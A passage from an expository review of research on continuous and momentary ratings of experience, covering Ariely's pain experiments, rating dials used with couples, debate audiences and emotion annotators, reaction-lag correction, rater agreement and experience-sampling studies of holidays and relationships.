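Continuous rating made people take less account of duration. Across both blocks, making a trial four times as long raised the overall rating by only 2.7 points, and the increase was smaller when people had been rating continuously. Continuous rating therefore reduced one distortion but made another worse. This makes sense if people were moving their overall rating towards the average of their continuous ratings, which does not depend on duration. Continuous rating would then help a person compare episodes of the same length, but could make it harder to compare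 episodes of different lengths.

### What the average rating predicted

Ariely also used regression to find which features of the momentary ratings predicted the verdict. The model included the peak, the final rating, the mean, the duration, the rates of change in the first and second halves, and a measure of improvement over time. Each feature's standardised coefficient is the number of standard deviations the verdict changes when that feature rises by one standard deviation and the others stay fixed.

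The coefficient for the mean was +0.127 when people rated continuously and −0.150 when they did not. Ariely speculates that people who appear to average their pain over time may do so only because an experimenter had them rate it as it happened.

Participants gave no momentary ratings in the block without continuous rating, so Ariely used each person's ratings from the other block. The model explained 68 percent of the variation in verdicts with continuous rating and 38 percent without it. Ariely points out that a weaker fit is to be expected, because a person's verdict on one squeeze should match the ratings from that squeeze better than ratings from another squeeze with the same pattern. The drop therefore does not show that people judge less consistently when they have not been rating.

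Ariely argues that borrowed ratings could explain a smaller coefficient for the mean, but that the negative sign suggests a real difference. This is less certain because the mean, the peak and the final rating overlap a great deal, so extra noise can shift weight from one to another and even reverse a sign. Some of the weight may have moved to the peak, whose coefficient was more than twice as large in the block without continuous rating (0.235 instead of 0.105). The negative coefficient also applies only when the peak, the ending and everything else in the model stay the same, so it does not mean that more pain on average led to a milder verdict. The narrower gap between rising and falling pressure is better evidence of reactivity, because it does not depend on borrowed ratings.

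If Ariely is right, average pain may have been the best predictor in the 2003 colonoscopy trial partly because the computer's prompts drew patients' memories towards the average. The prompts may also have weakened the effect of the gentler ending, which would then help more when patients aren't asked to rate their pain during the procedure. But the effect of rating may not carry over to this trial, because answering a prompt once a minute is much less demanding than moving a cursor continuously, and most of the patients had taken a sedative.

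### Why the first four seconds had to go

Ariely discarded the first four seconds of every continuous record because the cursor began each trial at 50, whatever the pressure was, and each key press moved it by only five points. Someone whose pain was at 90 from the start had to press the key eight times before the cursor reached that level. Until then, the record showed less pain than the person felt.

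Ariely concluded that the initial delay came from people still moving the cursor to where they wanted it, rather than from pain building up slowly, because the same delay appeared when the pressure began high and then fell. Unlike the lag that can affect a recording throughout, this delay comes from the cursor's starting position and ends once the cursor has caught up.

Discarding the first four seconds removes a tenth of a 40-second trial but two fifths of a 10-second one. When the pressure falls steadily, those seconds also contain the worst pain, so the peak and the mean both come out too low, with the largest error in the shortest trials. Ariely doubts that continuous rating is much use for short experiences. Fredrickson and Kahneman had the same problem because their slider returned to neutral before each clip. When they calculated average feelings, they left out the first ten seconds,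 about a third of a typical short clip.

### Dividing an experience into parts

Continuous rating might pull verdicts towards the average because it breaks an experience into pieces. Ariely and Zauberman (2000), in *On the Making of an Experience*, propose that people remember one overall value for each completed part of an experience, forget how it rose or fell within that part, and later judge the whole mostly by averaging those values.

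They illustrate this with an experience that improves from 4 to 9 in six steps. Suppose people judge any single stretch by taking the midpoint between its mean and its final value. The whole series 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 has a mean of 6.5 and ends at 9, so they would judge it at 7.75. The same series backwards ends at 4, which gives 5.25. Now divide the experience into three parts:

| | Parts | Value of each part | Average |
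|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | (4, 5), (6, 7), (8, 9) | 4.75, 6.75, 8.75 | 6.75 |
| Worsening | (9, 8), (7, 6), (5, 4) | 8.25, 6.25, 4.25 | 6.25 |

The difference between the two orders shrinks from 2.5 to 0.5. If every step were a separate part, it would disappear.

To test the idea, Ariely and Zauberman played annoying sounds to 54 students. The patterns contained the same sounds in different orders, and some versions had five-second silences between parts. All the students gave an overall rating at the end, and about half also rated their annoyance continuously. Without the silences, students rated patterns that ended by getting louder 30.1 points more annoying than patterns that ended by getting quieter. With the silences, the gap was 15.5 points. Continuous rating also narrowed the gap, but by less, from 27.6 points among students who judged only at the end to 18.5 among those who also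 rated throughout.

A second experiment, with 120 students, replaced the sounds with a simulated stock portfolio shown as a bar chart. The bars changed smoothly for some students and jumped in five steps for others. As before, stepped changes and continuous rating each made overall satisfaction depend less on the order of gains and losses.

Ariely and Zauberman suggest that people who rate continuously divide the experience up themselves, for instance into a quiet stretch, a louder one and a very loud one. Continuous rating and dividing the experience had similar enough effects to make this plausible, but the effects could have different causes. If continuous rating worked only by dividing the experience, it should have made less difference when the experience was already in pieces. There was no reliable difference of that kind in either experiment. This is only weak evidence against the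 idea, since Ariely and Zauberman deliberately kept the breaks subtle, and students may have divided the experience further.

Where the breaks fall may matter as well. *Differential partitioning of extended experiences* (Ariely and Zauberman, 2003) reports four later experiments in which more breaks led people to weight the parts more equally. Breaks at high or low points also changed the overall evaluation. Asking for interim ratings only at such points could therefore reduce one distortion but introduce another.

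Hands and Avons (2001), in *Recency and duration neglect in subjective assessment of television picture quality*, found that viewers gave a 30-second television sequence a lower rating when the worst picture came at the end than when it came at the beginning. This difference disappeared when viewers rated the picture continuously. The length of a fault had little effect on ratings, and its peak severity predicted them best.

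### A changed experience or a changed report?

Continuous rating might change how an experience feels or how people remember it. Attending to every small increase in pressure could make the ending less striking, or leave a fuller memory of the middle. Continuous rating might instead leave both the experience and the memory unchanged and affect only the number people report. A person who has just watched a cursor climb from 20 to 80 may feel that the overall rating should agree with those ratings, and choose a number in between. Ariely says the effect would then be only an artefact of the experiment.

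The vice experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the only evidence of what people remembered is the rating they typed immediately after each trial. Both explanations predict a milder rating for rising pressure and a worse one for falling pressure. Asking people which trial they would rather repeat would help, since a choice does not have to match any earlier rating.

The cold-water experiment is a rough version of this test. If continuous rating made falling pain seem worse in memory, students who turned the knob should have chosen the long trial less often than those without one. They did not, which slightly favours the idea that rating changes the report more than the memory. But the groups were so small that a real difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed.

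Evidence from brain scans weakly suggests the opposite. *Behavioral Experience-Sampling Methods in Neuroimaging Studies With Movie and Narrative Stimuli*, a review, describes findings that brain activity during emotional film clips differs between people who rate their feelings and people who only watch. Some of this difference may come from making decisions and moving a hand, so it doesn't show that the emotions changed. Isik and Vessel (2019), in *Continuous ratings of movie watching reveal idiosyncratic dynamics of aesthetic enjoyment*, cite another study, of amusing and sad films, in which continuous rating disrupted neither behavioural nor neural measures of emotion.

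In their own experiment, Isik and Vessel showed 30-second clips of landscapes and dance to two groups of 25 people. One group turned a dial throughout to show how much they were enjoying each clip, while the other only watched. Both gave an overall rating at the end. These ratings did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.064), and Isik and Vessel conclude that continuous rating did not materially change the experience.

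This contradicts Ariely less than it seems to. Isik and Vessel tested whether continuous rating raised or lowered overall ratings on average, and Ariely found no significant average shift either. In Ariely's vice experiment, continuous rating made some patterns seem milder and others worse, so the changes largely cancelled out. Finding the same effect in film clips would require comparing clips that improve with clips that get worse. Isik and Vessel also advise some caution because, when everyone watched the clips again and used the dial, people who had already used it the first time agreed less with one another in their overall ratings than before. Those using it for the first time showed no such drop.

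Winkler and Appel (2024), in *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli*, recommend continuous measures partly because stopping a story to ask questions would break the audience's absorption in it. A dial probably disrupts the story less, but Ariely's results suggest that using one can still affect the final verdict. Researchers who want both a record of each moment and an undisturbed judgment of the whole would do better to collect them from separate groups, though they could then no longer compare each person's memory with that person's own experience.

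## Couples, audiences and annotators using a rating dial

A couple cannot easily argue and report their feelings at the same time. In a study that began in 1980, the psychologists Levenson and Gottman filmed married couples talking, then had each spouse rate the conversation while watching the recording. This procedure, known as video-cued rating or video recall, produces a rating for every few seconds of the conversation without interrupting it.

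The Gottman Institute's *The Research* describes the set-up. The 30 couples arrived at the laboratory after at least eight hours without speaking to each other. They talked for 15 minutes about the events of the day, then for another 15 about a problem in their marriage. Each spouse came back separately to watch the tape and turned a dial along a nine-point scale, from very negative through neutral to very positive. Spouses were told to adjust the dial as often as necessary so that it always showed how they had felt during the conversation. A computer stored the dial's average position every ten seconds, giving 90 ratings for each conversation.

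These ratings are fine-grained but retrospective, whereas the colonoscopy patients used a version of the same method during the procedure. The recording reminds a wife what her husband said, when he said it and how she looked when she heard it, but it doesn't capture what she felt. She has to remember that, infer it from her expression, or report what she feels now as she watches. She also knows how the argument ended, and may rate an early insult more mildly if they later made up. But she doesn't have to combine 15 minutes into one number, so she avoids the errors that come from summing up.

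An earlier device, the talk table, collected ratings during the conversation. Partners took turns speaking, and rated the intended effect of their own remarks and the actual effect of their partner's. The Gottman Institute calls video recall the new way to get these ratings. Later researchers have shortened the delay between talking and rating. In *Using Bayesian Nonparametric Hidden Semi-Markov Models to Disentangle Affect Processes*, spouses watched the playback immediately after talking, with a large partition between them, and gave their ratings by moving a mouse along a coloured bar. The Gottman Institute now also sells the method as a service, in which couples film themselves, sometimes at home on a phone, and rate the videos with an on-screen dial.

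### Do the ratings capture what spouses felt?

Levenson and Gottman published a separate paper on the validity of the procedure in 1985. More recent ratings by couples offer a partial check. In *Sharing Concerns*, people watched a recording of a conversation with their romantic partner and continuously rated how worried they had been, then watched it again and rated their partner's worry. A person's average rating of their own worry correlated at 0.40 with their partner's rating of it, and at 0.27 with an outside observer's rating of how much worry showed on their face. People can hide worry, so a perfect correlation would be surprising. These correlations suggest that the ratings can distinguish worried people from calm ones, but they compare averages over whole conversations, so they don't show that anyone correctly identified when the worry occurred.

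Levenson and Gottman used the timing of the ratings to study how spouses react to each other. They looked for negative affect reciprocity, in which one spouse's bad feeling tends to follow the other's. A single overall rating could not reveal this pattern. In 1983 they reached 19 of the original couples again. According to the Gottman Institute, satisfaction had declined most in marriages where wives reciprocated their husbands' negative feelings but husbands did not reciprocate their wives'.

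This is evidence that a continuous record can predict something about a relationship years later, but the sample was only 19 couples, and the researchers also had four bodily measures from each spouse. With so many possible predictors, some will fit by chance. The same problem affects a better-known result from the original study, in which the link between the two spouses' bodily responses accounted for 60 percent of the variation in marital satisfaction. With 30 couples, ten predictors made of random numbers would account for about a third of the variation, on average. Levenson and Gottman found that the spouses' own ratings and other measures explained some further variation. To show that 90 ratings predict better than one, researchers would also need the same spouses to rate the conversation as a whole.

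Other researchers have used the method to predict which couples would separate within two years. In *Emotion dynamic patterns between intimate relationship partners predict their separation*, couples spent ten minutes discussing each other's most annoying characteristics and ten discussing the most valuable ones. After each talk they rated the recording second by second with a joystick. The researchers then used machine learning to make predictions from these ratings.

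### Dials in front of an audience

Continuous self-report is much older than the work on couples. According to *Full throttle*, researchers pioneered it in the 1930s, and its use grew from the mid-1980s. Its most public form is the audience dial, which viewers turn one way when they like what they hear and the other way when they don't. HuffPost describes how CNN showed undecided voters' reactions during presidential debates, with a green line for men and a yellow one for women. Each line rose above a neutral baseline when the group approved and fell below it when they disapproved.

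Mitchell (2015), in *Public Opinion, Thinly Sliced and Served Hot*, traces one such system, the Perception Analyzer, to a Cold War machine nicknamed Little Annie. American political consultants marketed the on-screen lines abroad, and broadcasters in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom adopted them. In Germany, two field studies during the 2017 election campaign used a virtual version of the dial to collect reactions from 1,191 and 1,058 people.

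Unlike the spouses, these viewers give momentary ratings. In a review of the method, Maier argues that it can help researchers study how individuals receive political messages, which is difficult with other techniques. A broadcaster that shows only the average loses this advantage. If 50 viewers turn their dials to +3 and another 50 to −3, the line stays at zero, just as it would if all 100 were bored. Separate lines for men and women reveal the disagreement only if opinions differ by gender.

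High dial ratings during a debate are also a poor substitute for asking viewers how they will vote. Someone may enjoy a joke by a candidate she would never support, or wince at an awkward answer from one she has already chosen. Testing how ratings relate to votes requires each viewer's trace (the full record of her dial positions) and her opinion before and after the debate. Otherwise, supporters who like everything their candidate does can look as though the debate persuaded them.

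### Rating a stranger's feelings

Engineers who build software to recognise emotions need recordings labelled with how someone felt at each moment. They usually get these labels from annotators, who watch the recording and rate a stranger's emotions. The most common scales are valence, from negative to positive, and arousal (also called activation), from calm to active.

An annotator can judge only what the person shows. The annotators in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* (2026) watched videos of therapy sessions and turned a mouse wheel to rate valence, then rated arousal separately. When a client's words did not match their face or voice, they prioritized the face and voice. A client who calmly described something terrible could therefore receive a fairly neutral rating.

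These annotators could also pause, go back and correct what they had entered. This is an advantage of rating a recording, since nobody can do it during a live debate or a medical procedure. However, each correction takes extra time and may reflect what the annotator has since learned about the session.

### From dial movements to a usable record

Researchers have to decide how finely to divide a trace before they can use it. Averages over ten seconds, as in the original couples study, hide brief reactions. If a spouse turns the dial from neutral (5) to very negative (1) for three seconds and keeps it at neutral for the other seven, the average is 3.8, which looks like mild displeasure. Shorter intervals preserve the reaction but suggest more precision than people can give. *Towards General Models of Player Experience* (2021), which analyses ratings of video game play, starts with a value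 every 250 milliseconds but averages these values over three-second windows, because people cannot react meaningfully every quarter of a second.

The next problem is lag, the time between an event and the rating that responds to it. Suppose a debate viewer hears a joke, an insult and a dull statistic, each lasting two seconds, followed by a pause. She likes the joke, dislikes the insult and doesn't care about the statistic. She takes two seconds to notice a feeling and move the dial.

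| Seconds | Event | Her feeling | Dial position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Joke | +3 | 0 |
| 2–4 | Insult | −3 | +3 |
| 4–6 | Statistic | 0 | −3 |
| 6–8 | Pause | 0 | 0 |

Without correction, the insult gets the positive rating meant for the joke, and the statistic gets the negative rating meant for the insult. Moving the whole trace two seconds earlier fixes this. Moving it only one second earlier gives the joke +1.5, the insult 0 and the statistic −1.5, so the insult looks harmless. The average over all eight seconds is zero in every version. Lag therefore does little harm when researchers want one score for a long episode, but it can badly distort ratings of individual moments. People who train artificial agents by reacting to them live respond with the same delay, so designers have to allow for it.

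### How long is the lag?

Real lags are often longer than two seconds. Mariooryad and Busso (2015), in *Correcting Time-Continuous Emotional Labels by Modeling the Reaction Lag of Evaluators*, studied recordings of people talking with an operator who played happy, gloomy, angry or pragmatic characters. They picked five clear emotional expressions and measured by hand how long six annotators took to respond to each. The average delay was 3.18 seconds for activation and 3.45 for valence. Most delays were between one and six seconds.

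Lags varied widely around these averages. For one of the five expressions, the fastest annotator changed the valence rating after 1.4 seconds and the slowest after 9.92. The same annotator could also be quick with one expression and slow with another. Half of the speaking turns in these recordings lasted less than 2.76 seconds, so an average lag was long enough for a reaction to be matched to the wrong turn.

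Measuring every reaction by hand would take too long, so Mariooryad and Busso also estimated the lag automatically. Software tracked the movements of the speaker's facial muscles. They then moved the annotations earlier in steps of 40 milliseconds, up to 15 seconds, and looked for the shift that made the face and the ratings match best:

$$\hat{\tau} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; I(\mathrm{EMO};\, \mathrm{ANN}_\tau)$$

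Here EMO stands for the facial movements, ANN with the subscript τ is the trace moved τ seconds earlier, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one signal reveals about another. They assumed that both signals follow a normal distribution. For a single trace, the formula for mutual information then reduces to

$$I = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1 - R^2)$$

where R² is the share of the variation in the ratings that a linear regression on the facial movements explains. In other words, the method looks for the delay at which the face best predicts the dial. If there were several peaks, Mariooryad and Busso chose the earliest one to favour shorter delays.

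The estimated lag for the whole dataset was 5.44 seconds for activation and 4.08 for valence, both longer than the averages measured by hand. For one annotator's valence ratings, the estimate was 10.88 seconds, about twice that person's average of 5.31 seconds on four clear expressions. Part of the estimated lag therefore probably comes from something else, such as a slowly changing opinion of the speaker or a weak connection between the speaker's face and the ratings.

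Even a crude correction can help, however. When a program sorted speaking turns into two emotional groups from facial movements, its accuracy was 55.8 percent with uncorrected labels. It rose to 63.1 percent when Mariooryad and Busso moved every annotation three seconds earlier, and to 63.0 percent when they shifted the annotations by their estimated delay instead. Across all the tests using faces, some form of shift improved accuracy in 48 of 54 comparisons. The benefit was less consistent for speech, and in one test with three levels of activation, shifting by the estimated delay lowered accuracy from 43.3 to 40.6 percent.

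These tests have no independent record of the true emotion at each moment. The correction also changed the labels used to score the program, so higher accuracy shows only that the shifted labels were easier to predict. Better timing is the most likely reason, especially since the shifts are close to the lags measured by hand.

*Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* (2022) describes a more direct method. The researchers marked exactly when laughter began and ended in six clips, inserted these clips into each annotator's task and measured how late they responded. They then moved all of that annotator's labels earlier by the average delay. This requires no assumption about how faces relate to feelings, but it works only if the annotator responds about as late on the other clips.

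That assumption may fail when the same annotator also rates subtler emotions. *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations* (2019) found that laughter needed smaller shifts than other speech. Its neural network could combine several delays and needed at least 8 components to predict arousal well and 16 to predict valence well. If everyone always took the same time to react, one component would have been enough. Delays above 7.5 seconds did not improve its predictions. A fixed shift of one to three seconds is still reasonable for many purposes, but it will misalign some reactions.

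Shifting also leaves a gap at the end. If a viewer reacts three seconds late and the recording stops with the film, it misses her reaction to the last three seconds. Researchers can avoid this by letting people keep rating for a few seconds after the film ends, which matters particularly if they are testing the effect of endings.

### Putting different raters on one scale

Annotators, like the participants in Ariely's vice experiment, differ in how they use a scale. A common remedy is to subtract each person's average from their ratings and divide by that person's standard deviation, a measure of how much their ratings vary. *Investigating Affect Mining Techniques for Annotation Sample Selection* (2025) reports that this significantly improved agreement between annotators of Finnish speech, although those annotators gave one rating per clip rather than a continuous trace.

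The adjustment also removes real differences. Suppose that, on a scale where 5 is neutral, one spouse is unhappy throughout and gives ratings of 2, 3 and 4, while the other is happy throughout and gives 6, 7 and 8. After the adjustment, both have ratings of about −1.2, 0 and 1.2. A researcher can still see when each spouse felt better or worse than usual, but not whether either of them enjoyed the conversation.

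Once the ratings are on one scale, researchers usually average them, but averaging ratings from people with different lags flattens the result. Suppose a second debate viewer has the same feelings as the first but takes four seconds to respond. Just as the first viewer's dial drops to −3 for the insult, the second viewer's rises to +3 for the joke. Their average at that moment is zero, although both reacted strongly and agreed completely. Correcting each person's lag before averaging avoids this.

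Some errors remain even after a good alignment. *Affective Priming in Emotional Annotations and its Effect on Speech Emotion Recognition* (2025) describes how annotators compare each clip with those they have just heard, so the same voice may seem calmer after an angry clip than after a quiet one. *A Novel Method for Human Bias Correction of Continuous-Time Annotations* proposes collecting extra comparisons between parts of a recording and using them to adjust the combined trace. The adjusted traces were more accurate on a task where the researchers knew the correct answer at every moment, but there is no such answer for checking ratings of feelings.

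### How well raters agree

The annotators of the therapy videos in *Multimodal Fusion with Pre-trained Models for Psychotherapy Outcome Prediction from Emotional Dynamics* reached average reliabilities of 0.74 for valence and 0.73 for arousal, measured by Cronbach's alpha. They had to reach 0.70 before they could contribute, and a licensed psychotherapist supervised them every month. These figures sound high partly because alpha describes the reliability of the whole group's average. For n raters whose traces correlate with one another at r on average, its standardised form is

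$$\alpha = \frac{n r}{1 + (n-1) r}$$

Six raters with an average pairwise correlation of 0.40 would have an alpha of 0.80. A group can therefore produce a fairly stable average even when its members often disagree.

Agreement between annotators looks weaker when measured by correlation. *Appraisal Dimensions Generalise Better than Emotion Labels for Cross-Age Affect Recognition* (2026) reports how closely annotators' continuous ratings matched within short sequences and over whole sessions.

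| What annotators rated | Correlation within sequences | Correlation over sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Whether events helped the person's goals | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| How well the person could cope | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Arousal | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Novelty | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Agreement was lower over whole sessions on every scale, perhaps because annotators gradually changed how they used the scales. Agreement was lowest for novelty, which depends on what the person in the video already knew, and more practice with the dial would not give annotators that knowledge.

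Continuous rating may also produce less detail than one would expect from the number of data points. In *Reading the Social Clock*, six observers rated the rapport between two people in one-minute excerpts. On average, each observer's ratings correlated at 0.40 with the mean of the other five. Most of the combined traces levelled off and showed few later swings. The observers may have formed an impression early and seen little reason to change it, in which case one rating at the end of the minute would have given the researchers nearly as much information.

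### What one dial cannot express

A dial has only one position at a time, so it cannot record opposite feelings together if they share a scale. Hutcherson, Goldin and colleagues (2005), in *Attention and emotion*, used a dial with extreme sadness at one end, extreme amusement at the other and neutral in the middle. This suited their films, which were mostly sad, funny or neutral. But someone who laughs at a funeral speech while feeling sad could not report both feelings, and setting the dial to the middle would wrongly suggest that she felt nothing. *Full throttle* presents a two-handed method that records valence and arousal at once, but these dimensions still cannot distinguish a mixture of joy and grief from a neutral mood. Distinguishing them would require separate scales for positive and negative feelings.

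A neutral position is ambiguous even for someone with simple feelings. She may have judged the moment neutral, or she may have no opinion, be distracted, or not have reacted yet. Mariooryad and Busso chose their five expressions for clarity, yet in 5 of 60 possible cases an annotator did not respond. We cannot tell from a recording of the dial whether those annotators missed the expression or saw it and thought their current rating was still right. A "no opinion" button would help only if people remembered to press it.

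The dial also doesn't record why a rating changed. A voter who turns it down while a candidate discusses taxes may dislike the policy, the candidate's tone or the opponent's smirk. Viewers could explain their ratings by writing comments as they watch, but writing takes far more attention than turning a dial.

### What rating takes from watching

Even turning a dial takes some attention. To test whether this weakens emotion, Hutcherson and colleagues scanned the brains of 28 young women while they watched nine two-minute film clips. Half of the women rated their feelings continuously and half only watched. All the women then watched the clips again and rated how they had felt the first time, so those who had only watched gave video-cued ratings.

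Hutcherson and colleagues found that, compared with only watching the films, rating did not reduce the emotion the women reported or activity in any brain region. It increased activity in several areas associated with examining one's own feelings, including the anterior cingulate and the insula. With only 14 women in each group, the study could have missed a modest reduction in emotion. The films were also chosen to provoke strong feelings, which a distraction may weaken less than mild ones. In an earlier brain-imaging study they describe, which used still images, reporting emotions reduced both reported sadness and activity in the amygdala and insula.

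*AffectTracker*, which presents a rating tool for virtual reality, warns that both the act of rating and the on-screen feedback can interfere with an experience. Rating a recording afterwards avoids this but takes more time. If six annotators watch a 15-minute conversation once for valence and again for arousal, they spend a total of three hours on it, not counting pauses or corrections. They may also miss things while attending to the dial. Someone rating a film can feel as sad as usual and still lose track of the plot, so a quiz on what happened would test for distraction more directly than a brain scan.

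## Spring-break travellers prompted during the trip: which ratings predict the next choice?

People cannot keep turning a dial throughout an eight-day holiday, so for experiences this long researchers use experience sampling, which prompts people for answers occasionally. *Validation of a Measure of Subjective Well-Being* credits the method to Csikszentmihalyi and Larson. The prompts often come at random times, so people cannot prepare for them, and an hour in an airport queue is as likely to be sampled as an hour on the beach. The average answer then estimates the average across all the person's waking moments.

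The day reconstruction method collects similar detail the next day. People write a diary of the day's episodes and judge each one, much as the spouses judged their arguments from tape. The method doesn't interrupt people during the day, but *Multi-Country Evaluation of Affective Experience* reports that the original paper version takes 45 to 75 minutes to fill in, so researchers have used it mainly with small convenience samples. Many researchers regard momentary methods as the gold standard, according to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013).

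### Forty-one students on holiday

Wirtz, Kruger and colleagues (2003), in *What to Do on Spring Break?*, tested whether feelings during a holiday or memories of it better predict who wants to go again. They began with 46 college students and lost five. The other 41 went to places such as Florida, Europe and Kentucky for 4 to 11 days. Most travelled with friends, and most had never been to their destination.

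| When | What the students reported |
|---|---|
| About two weeks before the trip | How they expected to feel |
| Two to four days before | The same predictions again |
| During the trip, at seven random times a day | How they felt at that moment |
| Two to four days after | How they remembered feeling |
| About four weeks after | The same memories again |
| About five weeks after | Whether they would take the same trip again |

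The questions stayed almost the same throughout, apart from the tense. Students rated five pleasant and five unpleasant emotions, and said how far they agreed with three statements about the holiday as a whole, such as "I am satisfied with this break". For the final question, they imagined that they had not taken the trip but knew what they now knew about it, and answered from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes).

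On average, the students rated the trip as both less positive and less negative while it was happening than they had predicted beforehand or remembered afterwards. All these differences exceeded half a standard deviation. Wirtz and colleagues suspect that people overlook the neutral moments. A student looking back may think of the beach party and the sunburn but not of the hours in between.

Students' memories of a trip can be exaggerated and still show who enjoyed it most. If every student remembered the holiday as one point better than it was, all 41 memories would be wrong, but they would rank the students in the same order as the live averages and predict the wish to return equally well. *How was your day?* (Neubauer, Scott and colleagues, 2020) treats matching scores and matching order as separate kinds of agreement. It cites an earlier study in which 30 people rated their mood seven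 times a day for two weeks and again each evening. On average, a person's evening ratings correlated with the day's momentary average at 0.66 for positive feelings and 0.68 for negative ones. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.94, although each was based on 14 days at most.

### What the path analysis found

The more favourably students had predicted, experienced or remembered their holiday, the more they wanted to repeat it. The correlations were weakest for predictions, higher for the live averages and highest for memories. Wirtz and colleagues then used path analysis, a set of linked regressions that estimates how each measure relates to the others when the rest stay fixed. In simplified form, it fits two equations:

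$$M = dE + eP + \text{error}$$

$$W = aM + bE + cP + \text{error}$$

Here P is the predicted experience, E the average of the live ratings, M the remembered experience and W the wish to go again. In the second equation, only a, the direct link from memory to the wish, was reliably different from zero, and this was true for positive emotions, negative emotions and the overall statements. In the first equation, the live average was strongly related to memory, and expectations also tended to influence memory beyond what the live ratings explained.

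The holiday itself could still have mattered. If all the measures are in standard deviations, d is 0.7, a is 0.6, and b, c and e are zero, a trip that is one standard deviation better in the moment raises the wish to repeat it by 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42 standard deviations. The whole effect passes through memory, so the live average drops out of the second equation, but a tour company that made its trips more pleasant would still get more people wanting to come back.

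Five weeks later, the holiday could influence a student's answer only through something that had lasted, probably memory. The final question also told students to use what they now knew. The analysis in effect tests whether a questionnaire about the holiday captures that lasting impression better than an average of the ratings made during the trip, and the questionnaire had some advantages.

Remembered satisfaction has an advantage in predicting the final answer because the two judgments are so alike. Someone who has agreed that she was satisfied with a vacation has nearly said that she would take it again. The final question also came only about a week after the memory questionnaire, so a feeling such as missing her travelling companions could have influenced a student's answers to both. These concerns are less serious for the emotion ratings, which resemble the final question less, and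 Wirtz and colleagues found a similar pattern when they included memories from a few days after the trip.

The analysis also used only the average of the live ratings, which ignores how long the holiday lasted and the order of its good and bad days. In the cold-water experiment, live ratings predicted students' choices fairly well, but only through the ratings at the end of each trial. The best or last day of the holiday might likewise have predicted more than the average did. Wirtz and colleagues argue that the live measure was more reliable because it combined dozens of answers. That is true of the average, but even 56 prompts over eight days can miss the one evening that made someone want to return. Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt (2020) note in *Recalling Experiences* that a retrospective question covers every moment of a period, including those that no prompt caught.

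The sample was also too small to rule out a direct effect of the live average. If that average had a true partial correlation of 0.3 with the wish to return, a study of 41 people would miss it about half the time. The study also measured only students' wish to return, which didn't require them to pay for a second trip or give up a different one. Wirtz and colleagues recommend measuring later behaviour directly.

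### Break-ups, colds and depression

Few studies have tested momentary and remembered ratings against what people later did. The colonoscopy patients' return rates gave weak support to remembered ratings. Oishi and Sullivan ran another such study, summarised in the World Database of Happiness as *Study Oishi & Sullivan (2006)*. Their 158 participants, all in new relationships, reported their happiness online every evening for 14 days and then looked back on the same period. Six months later, the researchers checked which couples were still together.

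Both measures predicted staying together, with coefficients of 0.79 for the daily reports and 0.88 for the retrospective one. When the analysis also included several measures of satisfaction with the relationship, the coefficient for retrospective happiness rose to 1.3 and remained significant, while the one for daily happiness fell to −0.66 and was no longer significant. This resembles the spring-break result, but Zygar-Hoffmann and Schönbrodt report that in the same study, daily ratings of satisfaction with the relationship predicted its survival better than retrospective ratings did, although they added no predictive power beyond a general question about the relationship.

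Data from the same couples therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether the couples rated their happiness or their relationship. People gave the daily reports at the end of the day, so those weren't momentary either. Either partner can end a relationship, so one person's memories can't fully predict a break-up, however accurately researchers measure them.

There is good reason to expect live ratings to predict some outcomes better. Conner and Barrett (2012), in *Trends in Ambulatory Self-Report*, argue that the body responds to stress as it happens, whereas people consult their memories when they plan. They describe a study in which momentary reports of stress predicted the thickness of the carotid artery wall, a sign of heart disease risk, while general questionnaires about stress did not. In another study, researchers exposed volunteers to a cold virus. Low positive feeling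 was associated with 2.9 times the odds of catching a cold when it was averaged from daily reports, and 1.6 times when it was measured by a questionnaire about how people generally feel.

This division of labour is plausible, but the comparisons don't quite test it. How someone generally feels differs from how she felt last week, and a questionnaire about last week might have predicted colds better than the general one did. An average of many daily reports is also steadier than a single questionnaire, which could explain part of its advantage. For choice, Conner and Barrett rely on the colonoscopy, cold-water and spring-break studies. They write that the students' recollections drove their decisions, although none of the students had booked anything.

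In *The Predictive Utility of Ecological Momentary Assessment Measures Versus Retrospective Self-Report Measures*, Zielke and Stewart searched two databases for studies that used both momentary and retrospective reports to predict the same outcome. They found only eight, with nine results. Momentary reports predicted better in five, retrospective reports in two, and two were unclear. They suggest that which kind predicts better may depend on whether the outcome is biological or behavioural. This fits Conner and Barrett's view, but nine results are too few to establish it. In *A direct comparison of the temporal stability and criterion validities*, Hudson, Lucas and Donnellan (2022) also note that relatively few studies have directly compared global measures of well-being with those based on particular experiences.

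*Are ecological momentary assessment measures of intervention change worth the trouble?* (Webb, Hilt and colleagues, 2024) examined whether using both kinds of measure adds anything to using one. It drew on four trials of meditation apps with 412 participants, most of them adolescents or students. The participants reported how much they were ruminating, meaning dwelling on their distress, both when an app prompted them and in ordinary questionnaires before and after the trial. Changes in the two measures were only modestly correlated, and each explained some of the improvement in depression that the other did not, so neither could replace the other. The questionnaires also showed larger improvements, perhaps because they are more sensitive or because people who have meditated for several weeks expect to have changed. However, rumination and depression changed over the same period, so the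 trials don't show that either measure can predict later outcomes.

### The wording of the question and the size of the peak

If remembered ratings predict choices, it matters how researchers ask for them. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, analysed four samples from Germany and Poland, with 1,889 participants and 131,575 momentary ratings of happiness. Participants answered four or five prompts a day for four weeks, then completed a final survey in which they all rated the statement "In general, I feel happy". They were also randomly assigned either to rate "Over the past 4 weeks, I felt happy" or to estimate their own average answer to the prompts.

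The average of the momentary ratings alone explained 46 percent of the variation in answers to the general question, 34 percent for the question about the past four weeks and 55 percent for the estimated average. Scharbert and colleagues then added each person's peak (the happiest point) and end as predictors, defining both first as single ratings, then as whole days and finally as whole weeks. The table gives the standardised coefficients, with asterisks marking statistically significant effects.

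| What counts as the peak or end | "In general" | "Over the past 4 weeks" | Estimated average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiest single rating | 0.13* | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Last single rating | 0.14* | 0.10* | 0.04 |
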